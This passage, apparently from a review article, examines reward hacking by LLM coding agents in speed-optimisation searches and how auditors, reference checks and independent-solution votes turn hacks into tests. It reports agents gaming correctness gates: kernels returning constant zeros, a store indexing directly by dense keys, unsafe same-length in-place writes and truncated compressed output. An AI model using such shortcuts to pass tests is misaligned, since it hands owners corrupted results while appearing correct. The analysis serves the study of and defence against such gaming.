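### The audit behind the 39.5 per cent figure

Ye and colleagues justify their use of proofs partly by citing an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5 per cent of the GPU kernels that an optimisation harness had accepted. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) audited a public collection of 8,920 model-written attempts, each ending in a kernel meant to replace a PyTorch module. They selected the 3,134 kernels of the most relevant types, such as matrix multiplication and softmax. Of these, 2,970 had a recorded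 speed-up, and 2,919 of those took floating-point input. Excluding failures caused by the compiler and other tools left 2,638. The collection doesn't record correctness separately, so "accepted" means that the original system had timed the kernel and recorded a speed-up.

Their verifier has twelve checks, ten of which apply to these kernels. It varies the input values, shapes and precision, runs the kernel five times on identical input, and inserts infinities and NaNs into the input. A NaN ("not a number") is the floating-point result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero. Some checks need a tolerance, but others are exact, such as whether the output has NaNs in the same places as the reference output. The 39.5 per cent, or 1,043 kernels, failed at least one exact check, so no choice of tolerance would have let them pass. Including the checks that use a tolerance, 62.1 per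 cent failed at least one check.

The verifier does not seem to be simply too strict, since it passed a kernel of Shah and Shrestha's own whose correctness they had established separately. It also rejected nineteen deliberately broken kernels. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) had earlier reported a similar result on a smaller scale. Sarkar planted typical language-model errors in nine kernels, all of which would still pass a test at a single fixed shape. Random testing against a high-precision reference caught all nine and passed all fifteen correct kernels. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can show that the usual test misses them, but not how often this happens with real kernels.

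The 39.5 per cent figure rests mostly on one requirement. Of the 1,043 kernels, 868 failed the check on NaNs and infinities, most often by returning an ordinary number where the reference returned one of these. Without that check, the figure falls to 8.7 per cent. Shah and Shrestha argue that a replacement for a PyTorch module must behave as the module does, and that hiding a NaN during training turns a visible error into silently corrupted data. That is a good reason for anyone who trains models to keep the check. For an owner who can guarantee that every input and result is finite, the check has little use and the 8.7 per cent figure is more relevant.

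The same requirement determines whether one of the four kernels that Zhang and colleagues confirmed as hacks is legitimate. The kernel computes running products along a row, stops when the product reaches zero, and leaves zeros for the rest. Zero times any finite number is zero, so this shortcut is correct for every finite input and fails only if a NaN or an infinity comes later in the row. One of the two models used to judge the code identified this exception, while the other incorrectly predicted wrong results for larger inputs. If inputs are guaranteed to be finite, the shortcut is a good optimisation, and it made the kernel 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

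### When the same shortcut is legitimate

Ye and colleagues give an exact form to the idea of specialisation. Let f be the original program, g a faster one, and P a property of the input that a program can check. The specialised program is correct if

for every x, if P(x) holds, then g(x) = f(x).

Outside P, g may return anything, so it is safe to deploy alone only if everyone who calls the program guarantees P. Otherwise, the program can check P on each call and run g if P holds or f if it doesn't. This guarded version is correct for every input, but the check adds running time.

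Suppose the specification for a key-value store contains the line "value size: 100 bytes", and the agent gives every value a slot of exactly 100 bytes. The store can find slot i by multiplying i by 100, so it needs no length or pointer for each value. If the length and pointer would have taken 12 bytes per value, this design saves 3 GB over 250 million keys. But if a client writes a 120-byte value, the store keeps only the first 100 bytes, reports success, and returns the truncated value on the next read.

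Whether this is a hack depends on what the line in the specification meant. If it was a promise that clients send only 100-byte values, then P is "the value is 100 bytes long", and the design is specialisation. If it described typical traffic, the store breaks the last-value rule on permitted input. The benchmark cannot show which reading is right, because it writes only 100-byte values. Adding a test that writes 101 bytes would not resolve this either, because it would catch a hack under the second reading but reject a correct store, perhaps the fastest one, under the first. Liu and colleagues found stores that do this, cutting or padding values of the wrong size, and they think the cause is an unstated production requirement.

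The store can avoid the dilemma with a guard that checks the length of each value and sends anything other than 100 bytes down a slower path. One of Liu and colleagues' best designs uses a similar check. Almost a quarter of the values in the Cachelib trace are empty and many others are very short, so it keeps values of up to seven bytes inside the index and writes longer ones to a log. It ran 1.40 times as fast as FASTER, an established store, and needed no guarantee about value sizes.

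Some specialisation needs no guarantee, because it affects only speed. For a workload that was half reads and half writes, Jitskit chose a rule that keeps recently used keys in memory. If the traffic changes, the store may slow down but will still return the right data.

Other properties hold during the benchmark but fail later. The Cachelib store numbers positions in each thread's log with 40 bits, which is enough for one terabyte, and never reclaims old space. Liu and colleagues list this among its design ideas, justified by the limited length of the trace, but that limit applies to the test and not to a deployed service meant to run for months. A thread writing 100 MB per second would use up the terabyte in about three hours.

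### Who has to decide

An auditor can tell from the code which property it relies on, but whether that property holds in use depends on the clients, the data and the owner's plans, which the code does not show. Liu and colleagues leave this judgement to people. In their experience, it became a large part of the human work, along with deciding which checks were missing. In practice, the auditor should state the property and the owner should accept or refuse it before a test is added to the gate.

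A benchmark's designers have to decide which kinds of specialisation are legitimate and tell whoever applies the rules. Zhang and colleagues let kernels rely on the shapes of the inputs but not on their values. However, they told the two judging models to apply a stricter rule, that a kernel must work on inputs of any shape and any values. Following those instructions, both models flagged two kernels with loops fixed at 64 and 128 steps, the sizes used in the benchmark. A manual review had to clear both kernels as legitimate.

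A shortcut can also be correct on every input and still be worthless. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench problems in which the operations cancel out, so the right answer is always zero. GPT-5.5 exploited this by writing kernels that return zeros, with speed-ups of up to 235 times. Those kernels would pass any correctness test, so Zhang and colleagues removed the problems.

Whether a speed-up is legitimate may depend on how a program gets its answer as well as what the answer is. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a library routine for addition. Calling the routine defeats the purpose of a task that asks for a hand-written addition kernel, but if the task is to hand-write matrix multiplication, the rules may allow the same call for a small final step. A checker that bans the routine everywhere will therefore reject good kernels, and one that allows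 it everywhere will accept kernels that skip the work. The paper's audit replaces the routine's result with random noise to see whether the kernel's output depends on it, then checks the result against the task's rules.

They used this approach to examine six existing checkers on 716 kernels. Of the kernels that a checker accepted and the audit could classify, 51.7 to 66.9 per cent failed the audit, depending on the checker. These are not failure rates for ordinary output, because the collection includes cases constructed for the purpose. The checkers also rejected 5.2 to 12.2 per cent of the 172 kernels in which the audit found no violation.

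## How does an auditor turn a reward hack into a new test?

Liu and colleagues' system, Jitskit, is a detailed example of a performance search that includes an auditor. It writes a complete key-value store from scratch, over 50 iterations in the main experiments, while the auditor adds tests to the correctness gate. If the auditor only rejected bad programs, it would have to detect the same trick each time it recurred. Once the auditor adds a test for the trick, the gate can check every later candidate for it with little extra work.

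### One pass through the loop

Jitskit takes its specification as three cards.

| Card | What it describes | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The machine and its limits | 64 virtual processors, 2.9 TB of fast disk, 8 GB of memory |
| Workload | The expected traffic | 250 million keys, 100-byte values, half reads and half writes, with a few very popular keys |
| Requirement | What must hold, and what to maximise | Four operations, consistent recovery after a crash, no half-written values, highest throughput |

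Liu and colleagues recommend making the environment and workload cards as specific as possible, because every detail gives the agent room to specialise. The requirement card is harder to write, because too much detail rules out good designs and too little leaves gaps that the agent can exploit.

Two agents produce each candidate. The planner reads the cards and the notes from earlier rounds, then proposes a design that specifies, for example, where to keep values and what to remove when memory is full. The coder turns the design into a working program. The agents have separate conversations because a single agent doing both jobs tends to fill its context with the code it is editing and then suggest small changes to that code.

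The candidate then goes through the gate. People write the initial tests, which cover five crash-recovery cases and check that the store still holds all 250 million keys after loading. If the candidate passes, the checker times it for 30 seconds and records cache hits, disk traffic and how often threads wait for one another. A third agent, the critic, uses these measurements to explain the result. For example, when the store often evicts data from memory and rarely finds what it needs there, the critic reports that the frequently used data do not fit in memory and suggests a different layout. The critic also keeps a list of failed ideas, with the evidence against them.

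Every N iterations the auditor reads the full source code and compares it with the cards, covering all the candidates since its last visit. It looks for behaviour that passes the tests but goes against the intent of the specification. Its main output is new tests, which join the gate from the next iteration. It also writes guidance on wider weaknesses, such as a design that works only at one memory setting. In outline, the loop is:

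```
gate = tests written by people
for i = 1 to 50:
    plan   = planner(cards, notes)
    store  = coder(plan, store)
    result = run gate on store
    if store passed: add speed and other measurements to result
    notes  = critic(result, notes)
    if i is a multiple of N:
        new_tests, guidance = auditor(cards, stores since last audit)
        gate  = gate + new_tests
        notes = notes + guidance
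```

In the run on Meta's Cachelib trace, the auditor ran every 15 iterations. If a hack appears in iteration 16, the auditor won't check it until iteration 30, by which time 14 more candidates may have been built on it.

Liu and colleagues say they wait to audit because of the expense, but this reason looks weak given their own figures. The Cachelib run took under 12 hours and cost $79, of which roughly 90 per cent went on the planner and coder, 9 per cent on the critic and 1 per cent on the auditor. A run of 50 iterations allows three audits on that schedule, so each cost about 26 cents. Auditing after every iteration would have added around $12.

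### From a direct-indexed array to a scrambled-key test

The Cachelib trace is a recording of requests to one of Meta's caches, with 63.4 million different keys. Before the run, the test driver had renumbered these keys as a dense range of whole numbers. The agent noticed that it could do without a hash function and use the key itself as a position in an array:

```
slot = key & (N - 1)
```

When the array size N is a power of two, this expression gives the remainder after dividing the key by N, so the program works like the round-two store in the toy run. With N = 2^26, or about 67 million, every key in the trace would have its own slot and every reply would be correct. But the test driver had numbered the keys densely, and the owner had not promised that keys would always be numbered this way.

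To turn this into a test, the auditor needs a property that every correct store has and this one lacks. A store's replies should not depend on which numbers are used as keys. Suppose π is a rule that renames every key and never gives two keys the same name. If the original run sends put(k, v) and get(k), the renamed run sends put(π(k), v) and get(π(k)), and a correct store returns the same values in the same order, so the auditor can reuse the original expected answers. The auditor's scrambled-key test reruns the existing suite with the keys renamed at random, using a seed hidden from the coding agent, because an agent that knew the seed could undo the renaming and go back to the array.

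Liu and colleagues call the renaming a random permutation but don't give its range. If the test only shuffled the numbers from 0 to 63.4 million among themselves, every key would still have its own slot and the shortcut would pass. The renamed keys have to spread well beyond the array, ideally over the full 64-bit range. With 63.4 million keys scattered at random over 2^26 slots, about 61 per cent would share a slot with at least one other key, and the store would start returning the wrong customer's data almost at once.

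The direct-indexed store failed the new test, and the agent replaced the array with murmur3, a standard hash function. According to the case study, this reduced throughput by 17 per cent. The catalogue of hacks instead lists 17 per cent as the gain from the shortcut, in which case removing it would reduce throughput by 14.5 per cent.

The test rejects any store that depends on consecutive keys, however the agent writes the code. It can't detect a store that depends on the number of keys, because renaming keys doesn't change how many there are. The final Cachelib store has this dependence, because it sizes its table for a number of keys known at the start and can't enlarge it.

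### Two faults that the gate caught

The other two shortcuts in the run involved threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time. Each thread had its own buffer in memory, where it collected recent values before writing them to disk. To save time, the agent let one thread copy a new value straight into another thread's buffer. Sometimes the buffer's owner was writing that section to disk during the copy, which produced a torn value, with some bytes from the old value and some from the new. The gate found torn values in 0.06 per cent of reads. The auditor then allowed only the thread that owned a buffer to write to it.

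Part of this fix was a rule for reviewing the source code, which requires the code to check that a buffer belongs to the current thread before writing to it. Such a rule is weaker than a test because an auditor must apply it correctly in each audit, whereas the gate runs every time.

The remaining shortcut is much harder to see. Next to each key, the store keeps an eight-byte word that records the value's position and length. Readers also use this word as a version number. A reader notes the word, copies the value and checks the word again, and if a write has changed it, the reader retries. The agent let a write replace a value in place if the new one had the same length. The position and length then stay the same, so the word doesn't change and the reader can't detect the write. If a client is replacing "AAAA" with "BBBB", a reader may get "BBAA", which no client ever stored.

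This occurred three times in 675 million reads, or once in 225 million. At that rate, the chance that a test with n reads shows at least one failure is

1 − e^(−n / 225,000,000).

A test with a million reads would therefore catch the fault 0.4 per cent of the time. The longest run that Liu and colleagues report checked up to 1.07 billion reads, which would catch it 99 per cent of the time. Both figures are uncertain because the failure rate is estimated from only three failures. The fix allows in-place writes only when the new value is strictly shorter than the old one, so the length, and therefore the word, always changes.

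Liu and colleagues present all three as shortcuts that the auditor caught. But they also report that the gate detected both threading faults, and according to the catalogue, ten code-audit passes missed the same-size one. Three audits fit into the Cachelib run, so most of those ten must have happened elsewhere. The direct-indexed array is the only one of the three that an auditor's test clearly caught.

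The auditor may still have helped expose the same-size fault. The catalogue's fixes for both threading faults include the same check, which writes the key into each value so that a reader can recognise damage. If the auditor added this check because of the cross-thread writes, then a test prompted by one hack exposed another that code reading had missed. The case study doesn't give the order of events in enough detail to tell.

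### How much of Jitskit's success is due to the auditor?

Jitskit beat the best comparable existing system on all 18 specifications that Liu and colleagues tried. The margin ranged from 7 per cent on a trace from Twitter to a factor of 4.6 on a workload with 95 per cent writes. FASTER and F2, the strongest of the existing stores, send all writes through one shared log, and 16 threads contend for it. Jitskit gave each thread its own log. When Liu and colleagues varied some of the settings of FASTER and F2 for two workloads, Jitskit was still at least 1.13 times as fast as the best result.

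For comparison, plain Claude Code received the same cards, model (Claude Opus 4.7) and number of iterations, but had no planner, critic or auditor. It came close to Jitskit with 8 GB of memory and an even mix of reads and writes. It was 1.1 times slower on the Twitter trace, 1.3 times slower on Cachelib and up to 5.4 times slower on the write-heavy workloads. It reward-hacked on four other specifications. On one of these, a write-only workload, it used the same kind of direct-indexed array that the auditor had blocked on Cachelib.

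That is suggestive, since the same trick survives in a run without an auditor and disappears in a run with one. But plain Claude Code also lacked the planner and the critic, so the comparison can't isolate what the auditor contributed. Liu and colleagues did test some components separately:

| What they changed | Millions of operations per second |
|---|---|
| Coder alone | 1.93 |
| Coder and planner | 2.13 |
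| Coder, planner and critic | 2.14 |
| Full system without the detailed measurements, only final speed | 0.57 |

The detailed measurements mattered far more than the planner or critic. (FASTER's result on this workload was 0.93.) None of the rows covers a run without the auditor. The first three come from runs of only 20 iterations, in which no variant failed a test, so they provide little evidence about correctness. The paper's evidence that the auditor catches real hacks is the Cachelib run, a single case study by the people who built the system.

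It is also unclear how much of the auditing the auditor did, because people still had to decide which checks were missing and which gains were hacks. Validated tests can carry over from one run to the next, with or without human review, so some runs may have started with tests that the auditor wrote earlier or that people corrected.

A fair trial would run the same specifications several times with and without the auditor, then check all the final stores with tests not used in any of the runs. It would report the share of final stores that are wrong, because a working auditor may well lower the measured speed, as the 17 per cent loss shows.

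### Defects that survived the audits

Liu and colleagues reviewed their finished stores against the standards of a production system and reported that none of them reclaims disk space from overwritten values. Several shut down when they reach fixed limits, and one has a buffer that silently overwrites old keys when it is full.

One store for a read-heavy workload loses data in a less obvious way. When a key's slot is taken, the program tries other slots, and after 64 attempts it drops the write. The code includes a comment that this "should be extremely rare", but that depends on how full the table gets. If each slot it tries is occupied with probability a, independently of the others, all 64 are occupied with probability a^64. This is about 5 in 10^20 for a half-full table, which is negligible, but about 1 in 850 for a table that is 90 per cent full. In tables that try neighbouring slots,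 the risk is higher than these estimates because occupied slots tend to cluster.

They trace such defects to two sources. Some arise because the evaluation only approximates real use. For example, a log doesn't fill up in 30 seconds, so a store that never reclaims space has no disadvantage. Longer and more varied tests help with these. Others, such as the long pauses during checkpoints, arise because nobody wrote the requirement down, and a more expressive specification helps there. The dropped writes fall somewhere between the two, and they suspect testing may not be enough for such cases.

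This explanation is reasonable, but it is somewhat too generous to the auditor. The auditor's job was to find unhandled edge cases by reading the code, and the comment about dropped writes was in the code. A test for the missing space reclamation would not be hard to write either, and to think of it the auditor would only need to imagine the store running for longer than the benchmark does. The auditor could give the store 10 GB of disk and overwrite the same gigabyte of data twenty times. A store that reuses space would pass, and one that doesn't would run out of disk halfway through.

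The defects also affect the speed comparison. FASTER reclaims space continuously and ensures that no thread is still reading memory when another thread reuses it. The Cachelib store never frees the memory in its buffers and has no such safeguard, so some of its 40 per cent advantage over FASTER may come from leaving out work that a long-running service needs.

### Jitskit outside Berkeley

In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried Jitskit on different hardware, using machines that share memory either over a network (RDMA) or through a direct hardware link (CXL). With a budget of $50 on the RDMA system, Jitskit produced a fast store that lost updates, meaning that one change can vanish when two clients change the same record at about the same time. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to gaps in how their written requirements described consistency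 across several operations. On the CXL system, Jitskit wrote a fast store with a data race, meaning that threads used the same memory without proper coordination. The tests did not detect the race, and the researchers found it by inspecting the code.

At the Cachelib run's average of about $1.50 per iteration, $50 would pay for roughly 33 iterations, or two audits if they came every 15. Zheng and colleagues do not say what the auditor examined or which tests it added, so the failures can be attributed only to the whole system. They also use the two examples to argue for formal proofs, and a run in which the auditor had worked would have supported that argument less well. Even so, both faults involve operations that overlap in time, and in the Cachelib run, too, it was the gate that detected the faults of this kind.

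The gate could do so because it made hundreds of millions of reads per candidate. Testing on that scale may not be practical everywhere. In the Hong Kong group's experiments, measuring a single candidate's speed at different thread counts already took about four hours, so 50 iterations would take more than eight days.

Many of the Jitskit researchers have turned to proofs for problems like these. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) develop a program and its proof together, because consistency in a distributed system has to hold for every possible order of events and testing can't cover them all.

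### Auditors in other systems

An auditor can flag hacks for exclusion instead of writing tests. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a search system in which a separate agent reads every candidate that passes evaluation. If the agent judges a candidate to be a hack, Vesper excludes it from the pool used to breed new programs. This avoids Jitskit's delay of up to 15 iterations and prevents later candidates from inheriting the hack's code. However, the agent has to recognise the same trick again each time it appears.

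The closest match to Jitskit's auditor comes from *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on evaluating coding agents. It starts with programs that have already passed a benchmark's official tests. An audit agent breaks the task description into separate requirements, looks for any that the program may violate, and writes a test for each suspected fault. Each test must fail on the audited program and pass on the benchmark's reference solution. A second agent then checks that the task asks for the behaviour being tested.

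As with the scrambled keys, a hack in one of Yao and colleagues' examples led to a proposed new test. A task required the compressed version of some data to be smaller than another compressed version, and the official test compared only their lengths. A model's program met the requirement by cutting off the end of the compressed data, which made it impossible to decompress. The proposed test decompresses the result.

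Yao and colleagues found that 1,545 of the 4,487 programs that had passed the official tests on five benchmarks, or 34.4 per cent, violated a requirement of the task. Most of the tasks were ordinary software work with no reward for speed, and many of the failures were oversights, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often an auditor would find violations in a search like Jitskit's.

A cheaper version of the method reuses tests across programs. An agent first adds tests for requirements that the official suite neglects. The auditor then examines randomly chosen programs, and each test that exposes a fault in one program runs on all the others for the same task. On three of the benchmarks, this version found 72.4 per cent of the faulty programs at 15.4 per cent of the cost. Some of the saving comes from the tests the agent wrote before seeing any program. But the result supports the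 main economic argument for turning a hack into a test, which is that programs for the same task often fail in the same way, so one careful reading can rule out many of them.

In TestJack, though, the programs are already finished when the audit begins, while in Jitskit the agent keeps writing after each new test, with the same incentive to find whatever the gate still misses. Reusing a test on old programs shows that it catches repeated mistakes, but an agent that is still searching may respond to the test by making a different mistake.

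## How can a machine-written test be trusted?

A test pairs an input with a claim about what the program should do with it, and an auditor can get that claim wrong. Software testers call the source of correct answers an *oracle* and the difficulty of finding a reliable one the *oracle problem*. Yao and colleagues point out that when a language model writes the expected answer, a failed test does not prove that the program, rather than the test, is wrong.

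A wrong test can steer a search away from good designs. Suppose the specification of a key-value store allows it to lose the last second of writes in a power cut. The auditor reads a fast candidate and notices that it holds new values in memory before writing them to disk. It then writes a test that kills the store right after a put and fails if the value is missing on restart. Every store that writes to disk in batches now fails, and the fastest correct design is probably one of them. The agent goes back to writing each value separately. In a system like Jitskit, where the critic keeps a list of failed ideas, the critic would add batching to that list.

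The owner may never find out, because customers will eventually complain about a broken store but not about a correct one that is slower than it could have been.

Small error rates also add up. If each of m added tests has an independent chance e of rejecting a particular correct design, the design fails at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − e)^m.

With 30 tests and an e of 2 per cent, the risk is about 45 per cent. To hold it at 5 per cent, e would have to be no more than 0.17 per cent. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however. An auditor that misreads one clause may write five tests from the same misreading, and all five will reject the same designs. The total risk is then lower than the formula gives, but comparing the five tests would not reveal the mistake because they all contain it.

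### Passing on the reference and failing on the hack

An obvious precaution is to run each new test on the reference solution and discard the test if the reference fails. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan measured how often machine-written tests fail this check. Most of the paper's later corrections came from running code that a language model had only read.

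Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from Python projects, each with the developers' fix and tests. The model used the error logs from failed attempts to write patches more likely to pass. On 14 of the 49 tasks, at least one wrong patch passed the project's tests. One such patch worked only for the database name used in the test. The 134 models and agents that Rajan compared solved these 14 tasks 14.14 percentage points more often than the other 35, after allowing for difficulty. In a smaller sample from R2E-Gym, another collection of programming tasks, a similar share had weak tests (four of 16).

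On three of the 14 tasks, the only "wrong" patches that passed were the developers' fix, which Claude had reproduced instead of writing a faulty one. Excluding these leaves 11 tasks, or 22.4 per cent. Rajan also found that the 14-point gap was indistinguishable from the gap that randomly chosen flags produce, so it is not evidence that models benefit from weak tests.

The part of the paper most relevant to auditors is a loop for repairing weak test suites, which Rajan tried on 11 tasks. Claude writes a test meant to block a hack. The loop runs the test on the developers' fix and discards the test if the fix doesn't pass. A language-model judge, polled three times, then reads each remaining test and decides whether it would catch the hack. If a task still has an unblocked hack, Claude tries again, for up to three rounds in all.

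Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the developers' fix. One of the faulty tests asserted that a function named escape turns HTML codes into ordinary characters, when it does the reverse. Another supplied the same argument twice and crashed. The judge had approved both in an earlier run without the reference check. It had reasoned about what the tests would check if they worked and overlooked the errors in them.

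| Version of the loop | Tasks reported as repaired, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Judge only | 10 |
| Reference check and judge, no retries | 3 |
| Reference check, judge and retries | 9 |
| The same, with a plainer retry prompt | 9 |
| The same, with the judge polled once | 8 |

The 3 is Rajan's projection, made by applying the reference check afterwards to the tests from the judge-only run. The first version of the paper concluded that retries produce most of the benefit and that the wording of the retry prompt hardly matters.

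But every row of the table depends on the judge. A useful test has to pass on the reference and fail on the hack, and the loop checked only that it passed on the reference. When Rajan also checked that the tests failed on the hack, this confirmed one of seven claimed repairs. The other two of the nine repairs must have been on tasks where the supposed hack was a copy of the developers' fix. A test that passes on the fix also passes on a copy of it, so the judge must have been wrong that those tests blocked anything. The rise from 3 to 9 was mostly a rise in the number of tasks with tests that ran properly and convinced the judge.

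The 62 per cent failure rate is still valid, but it is hard to generalise to other auditors. It comes from one author, one family of models and a handful of tasks in two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Many of the 105 tests came from the same tasks, so a few awkward tasks could account for a large share of the failures. Some of the tests were also bound to fail. Rajan looked closely at six tests that the judge had approved and the developers' fix had failed, and two of them were meant to block copies of that fix, which no test can do without also rejecting the fix itself.

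Rajan recommends replacing the judge's opinion with the result of running the test on the hack. This is still sound practical advice, because running a test on two programs takes little work compared with writing it. A check that crashes or gets skipped should count as a failure.

### Tests that fit the reference too closely

These two runs would not have shown that the power-cut test wrongly rejects the batching store. If the reference solution writes every value straight to disk, it passes the test, and the batching store still fails. The test gives the right result in both runs even though it is wrong, because the reference does more than the specification requires.

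The second agent in TestJack checks that the task asks for the behaviour being tested. Without this check, a test could reject any program that doesn't share the reference solution's incidental details, such as the exact wording of its error messages. Yao and colleagues have the agent judge each test from the task description alone, without using the reference to work out what the task requires.

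In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show how often the problem arises when tests start from the reference. They used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in two stages. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the lines of code that the developers' fix affects, including lines the existing tests never ran. It then wrote *mutants*, altered versions of the fix that still pass the original tests. Three language models voted on whether each mutant behaved the same as the fix. GPT-5 added a test whenever a mutant judged different passed the new tests, and loosened any test that failed a mutant judged identical.

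The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, and affected 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. The mutant stage contributed more than the coverage stage, which raised the number of affected tasks only from 190 to 198. This suggests that running a line of code does little to catch an error in it unless the test also checks the behaviour that the error changes.

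A manual inspection found over-strict tests in 53 of the 500 tasks, even after a step meant to loosen such tests. Yu and colleagues corrected these by hand before counting the results. This was better than dropping the tasks, because the corrected tests still exposed at least one wrong patch in 45 of them, accounting for 501 of the 2,184 rejections. The risk of over-strict tests is probably higher than this one in ten when the search is for speed. Two fixes for the same bug often look alike, but a fast store has almost nothing in common with a slow reference, so it has more chances to differ in ways that don't matter.

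The idea of using correct variants to find tests that are too strict could help here. Before a new test is added to the gate, the checker can run it on earlier candidates that the auditor has cleared, or a separate agent can attempt the task honestly to see whether its solution passes. A failure doesn't settle whether the test or the program is wrong, but the owner will know where to look.

### Requirements that nobody stated

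In one of Yu and colleagues' main examples, a program passes a database password to another program. Their new test uses a number as the password, and 25 patches fail it because they don't convert the number to text. Their summary of the task does not mention numeric passwords. They treat the conversion as part of the task because the receiving function accepts only text, but a developer who had only seen text passwords might disagree.

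In such cases, Yao and colleagues fault the program if it breaks a requirement that the task description states. If the description only implies the requirement, they count how many models skipped it. A model counts as skipping it when most of the programs it wrote for the task fail the test. If more than half of the models skip the requirement, Yao and colleagues call it ambiguous and blame the description instead of the programs.

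By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks written from scratch, have at least one ambiguous requirement. One task requires a flag that records whether a text window is following the newest output. The reference sets the flag to false whenever automatic scrolling is off. All 30 audited programs set it to true if the window is at the end, even when automatic scrolling is off. The task description allows either behaviour, but a test taken from the reference would have failed all 30 programs.

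The rule seems risky in a search for speed, because skipping a time-consuming requirement makes any candidate faster. All the stores that Liu and colleagues synthesised stop writers during a checkpoint. If nobody had written down that this was unacceptable, a majority vote of the stores would classify the requirement to keep writers running as ambiguous. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that agents may recognise an implied requirement and skip it anyway.

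Ambiguity also weakens the case for reusing tests to cut costs. The cheaper version of Yao and colleagues' audit, which reuses tests across programs, rejected 1,863 programs on three benchmarks, but the full audit had rejected only 49.2 per cent of those. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to underspecified descriptions, and add that the cheaper version does not review a test again for each program it rejects. They treat the full audit as the standard, though it may also be wrong. Jitskit reuses its auditor's tests in the same way.

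In the comparison, SWE-ABS had about the same precision as the cheaper audit, at 50.4 per cent, but found only 9.9 per cent of the faulty programs, against the audit's 72.4 per cent. SWE-ABS writes its tests before it has access to any of the programs, so it has to predict where they will go wrong.

The measured rate of faults can depend heavily on how strictly they are confirmed. Rajan examined 1,344 programs that had passed a newer version of DeepSWE and found that 542, or 40 per cent, gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two language models reviewed these differences and agreed that 47 of the programs were wrong. A stricter review, also by a model, confirmed only 12 of the 47, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan's rate of confirmed faults is therefore 0.9 per cent, whereas Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5 per cent of the passing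 DeepSWE programs they audited. The two studies used different models, programs and versions of the benchmark, and Rajan describes the lower figure as a minimum. But 40 and 43.5 per cent are close enough to suggest that the studies differ more in what they count as a fault than in how often programs depart from the reference.

### Votes among independent solutions

Programming contests are unusually well suited to checking machine-written tests because many people solve the same problem independently. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) audited the hidden tests of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. For each of 106 problems, a coding agent wrote up to 50 inputs. It saw only the problem statement and one correct human solution, not the official tests or the programs under audit. Agreement among eight accepted solutions determined the right output for each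 input.

Tests written by one agent, OpenAI's Codex, repeatedly failed 729 programs that AtCoder had accepted. Xie and colleagues then held a wider vote among 80 accepted programs, and its answer matched the failing program's in 125 cases. All but two of these cases came from a single problem, on which the eight programs in the original vote had produced the wrong answer. Another 15 failures were only rounding differences. That left 589 wrong programs among the 20,375 accepted ones sampled. Tests from four other agents raised the total to 906. People checked 203 of these findings and overturned none.

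Even if a test's expected output is correct, the test is invalid if the specification doesn't allow its input. For instance, if a contest problem promises that a network has no loops, a program that fails on a network with loops is not wrong. For each problem, Xie and colleagues had a language model write a program that decides from the statement alone whether an input is allowed. Across the five agents, they kept 906 programs and dropped 1,094, because every input that had made the dropped programs seem wrong broke the problem's rules. In our key-value store, a test that uses the key 2^64 would be invalid for the same reason, since the specification only allows keys up to 2^64 − 1.

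Xie and colleagues also measured how much the agents' tests miss, using 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected. Each agent's tests caught between 91.9 and 93.2 per cent of them, while the official tests, rerun on the same equipment, caught 93.6 per cent. The same number of random inputs caught 10.9 percentage points fewer than the official tests. Codex's tests still missed 1,136 programs that the official ones caught, so they recommend using the agents to supplement expert-written tests.

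A further experiment used 41 problems from another contest site, Codeforces, all published after the model's training data ended. Only the sample tests were public. Xie and colleagues compared an agent's tests against those samples, random inputs and three published test generators, using 63 wrong programs that passed the samples. With 50 inputs, the agent's tests caught 95.2 per cent of the programs and the best generator, CodeContests+, caught 80.9 per cent. With 20 inputs, the agent led by 12.9 points, but the margin of error for that lead included zero. The percentages are relative, because a program counted as wrong only if at least one method exposed it.

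Being able to run the tests probably helped. A different model caught 66.5 per cent of a similar pool when it wrote tests in a single reply without seeing results, and 90.3 per cent when it could run and revise them. The comparison also changed the prompt and did not control for the amount of computation, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from running the tests.

All of this depends on having several correct solutions and one right output for each input. Xie and colleagues have not extended their method to tasks without accepted solutions.

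### When there is no reference solution

A storage system written from scratch has no accepted solutions to compare against. Its developers can have language models write several versions and take the most common output as correct, but the versions tend to make the same mistakes. Xie and colleagues checked 1,795 Codeforces inputs this way, and on 15 of them a wrong answer was more common than the right one. Developers can also use other checks, each of which catches some errors and misses others.

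The owner can write a slow, simple model as the reference, such as the list of puts described earlier, with deletes added. Suppose the candidate has a fault in the code that clears out old data, and a deleted key reappears during a long run of random requests. The model returns "empty" for that key but the candidate returns "ann", which exposes the fault.

The model can't reveal faults in anything it leaves out, such as memory use, crash recovery or long pauses. It also gives only one answer when several are right. Ten overlapping requests can take effect in up to 3,628,800 (10!) different orders, so the checker has to search for an order consistent with the replies instead of comparing them with a single list of expected replies. If a language model writes both programs, both may contain the same misreading, such as treating a stored value of zero length as a missing key, and comparing them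 won't reveal it.

A test can check how outputs relate to each other without knowing the right answers. The scrambled-key test did this by checking that renaming the keys did not change the replies. Similarly, the order of the puts should not matter if every put uses a different key. The checker can load the same data in two different orders and read everything back each time. This could expose the store that silently drops a write after 64 failed attempts to find a slot. Once the table is nearly full, the keys that arrive last are the most likely to disappear, so the two runs will lose different keys.

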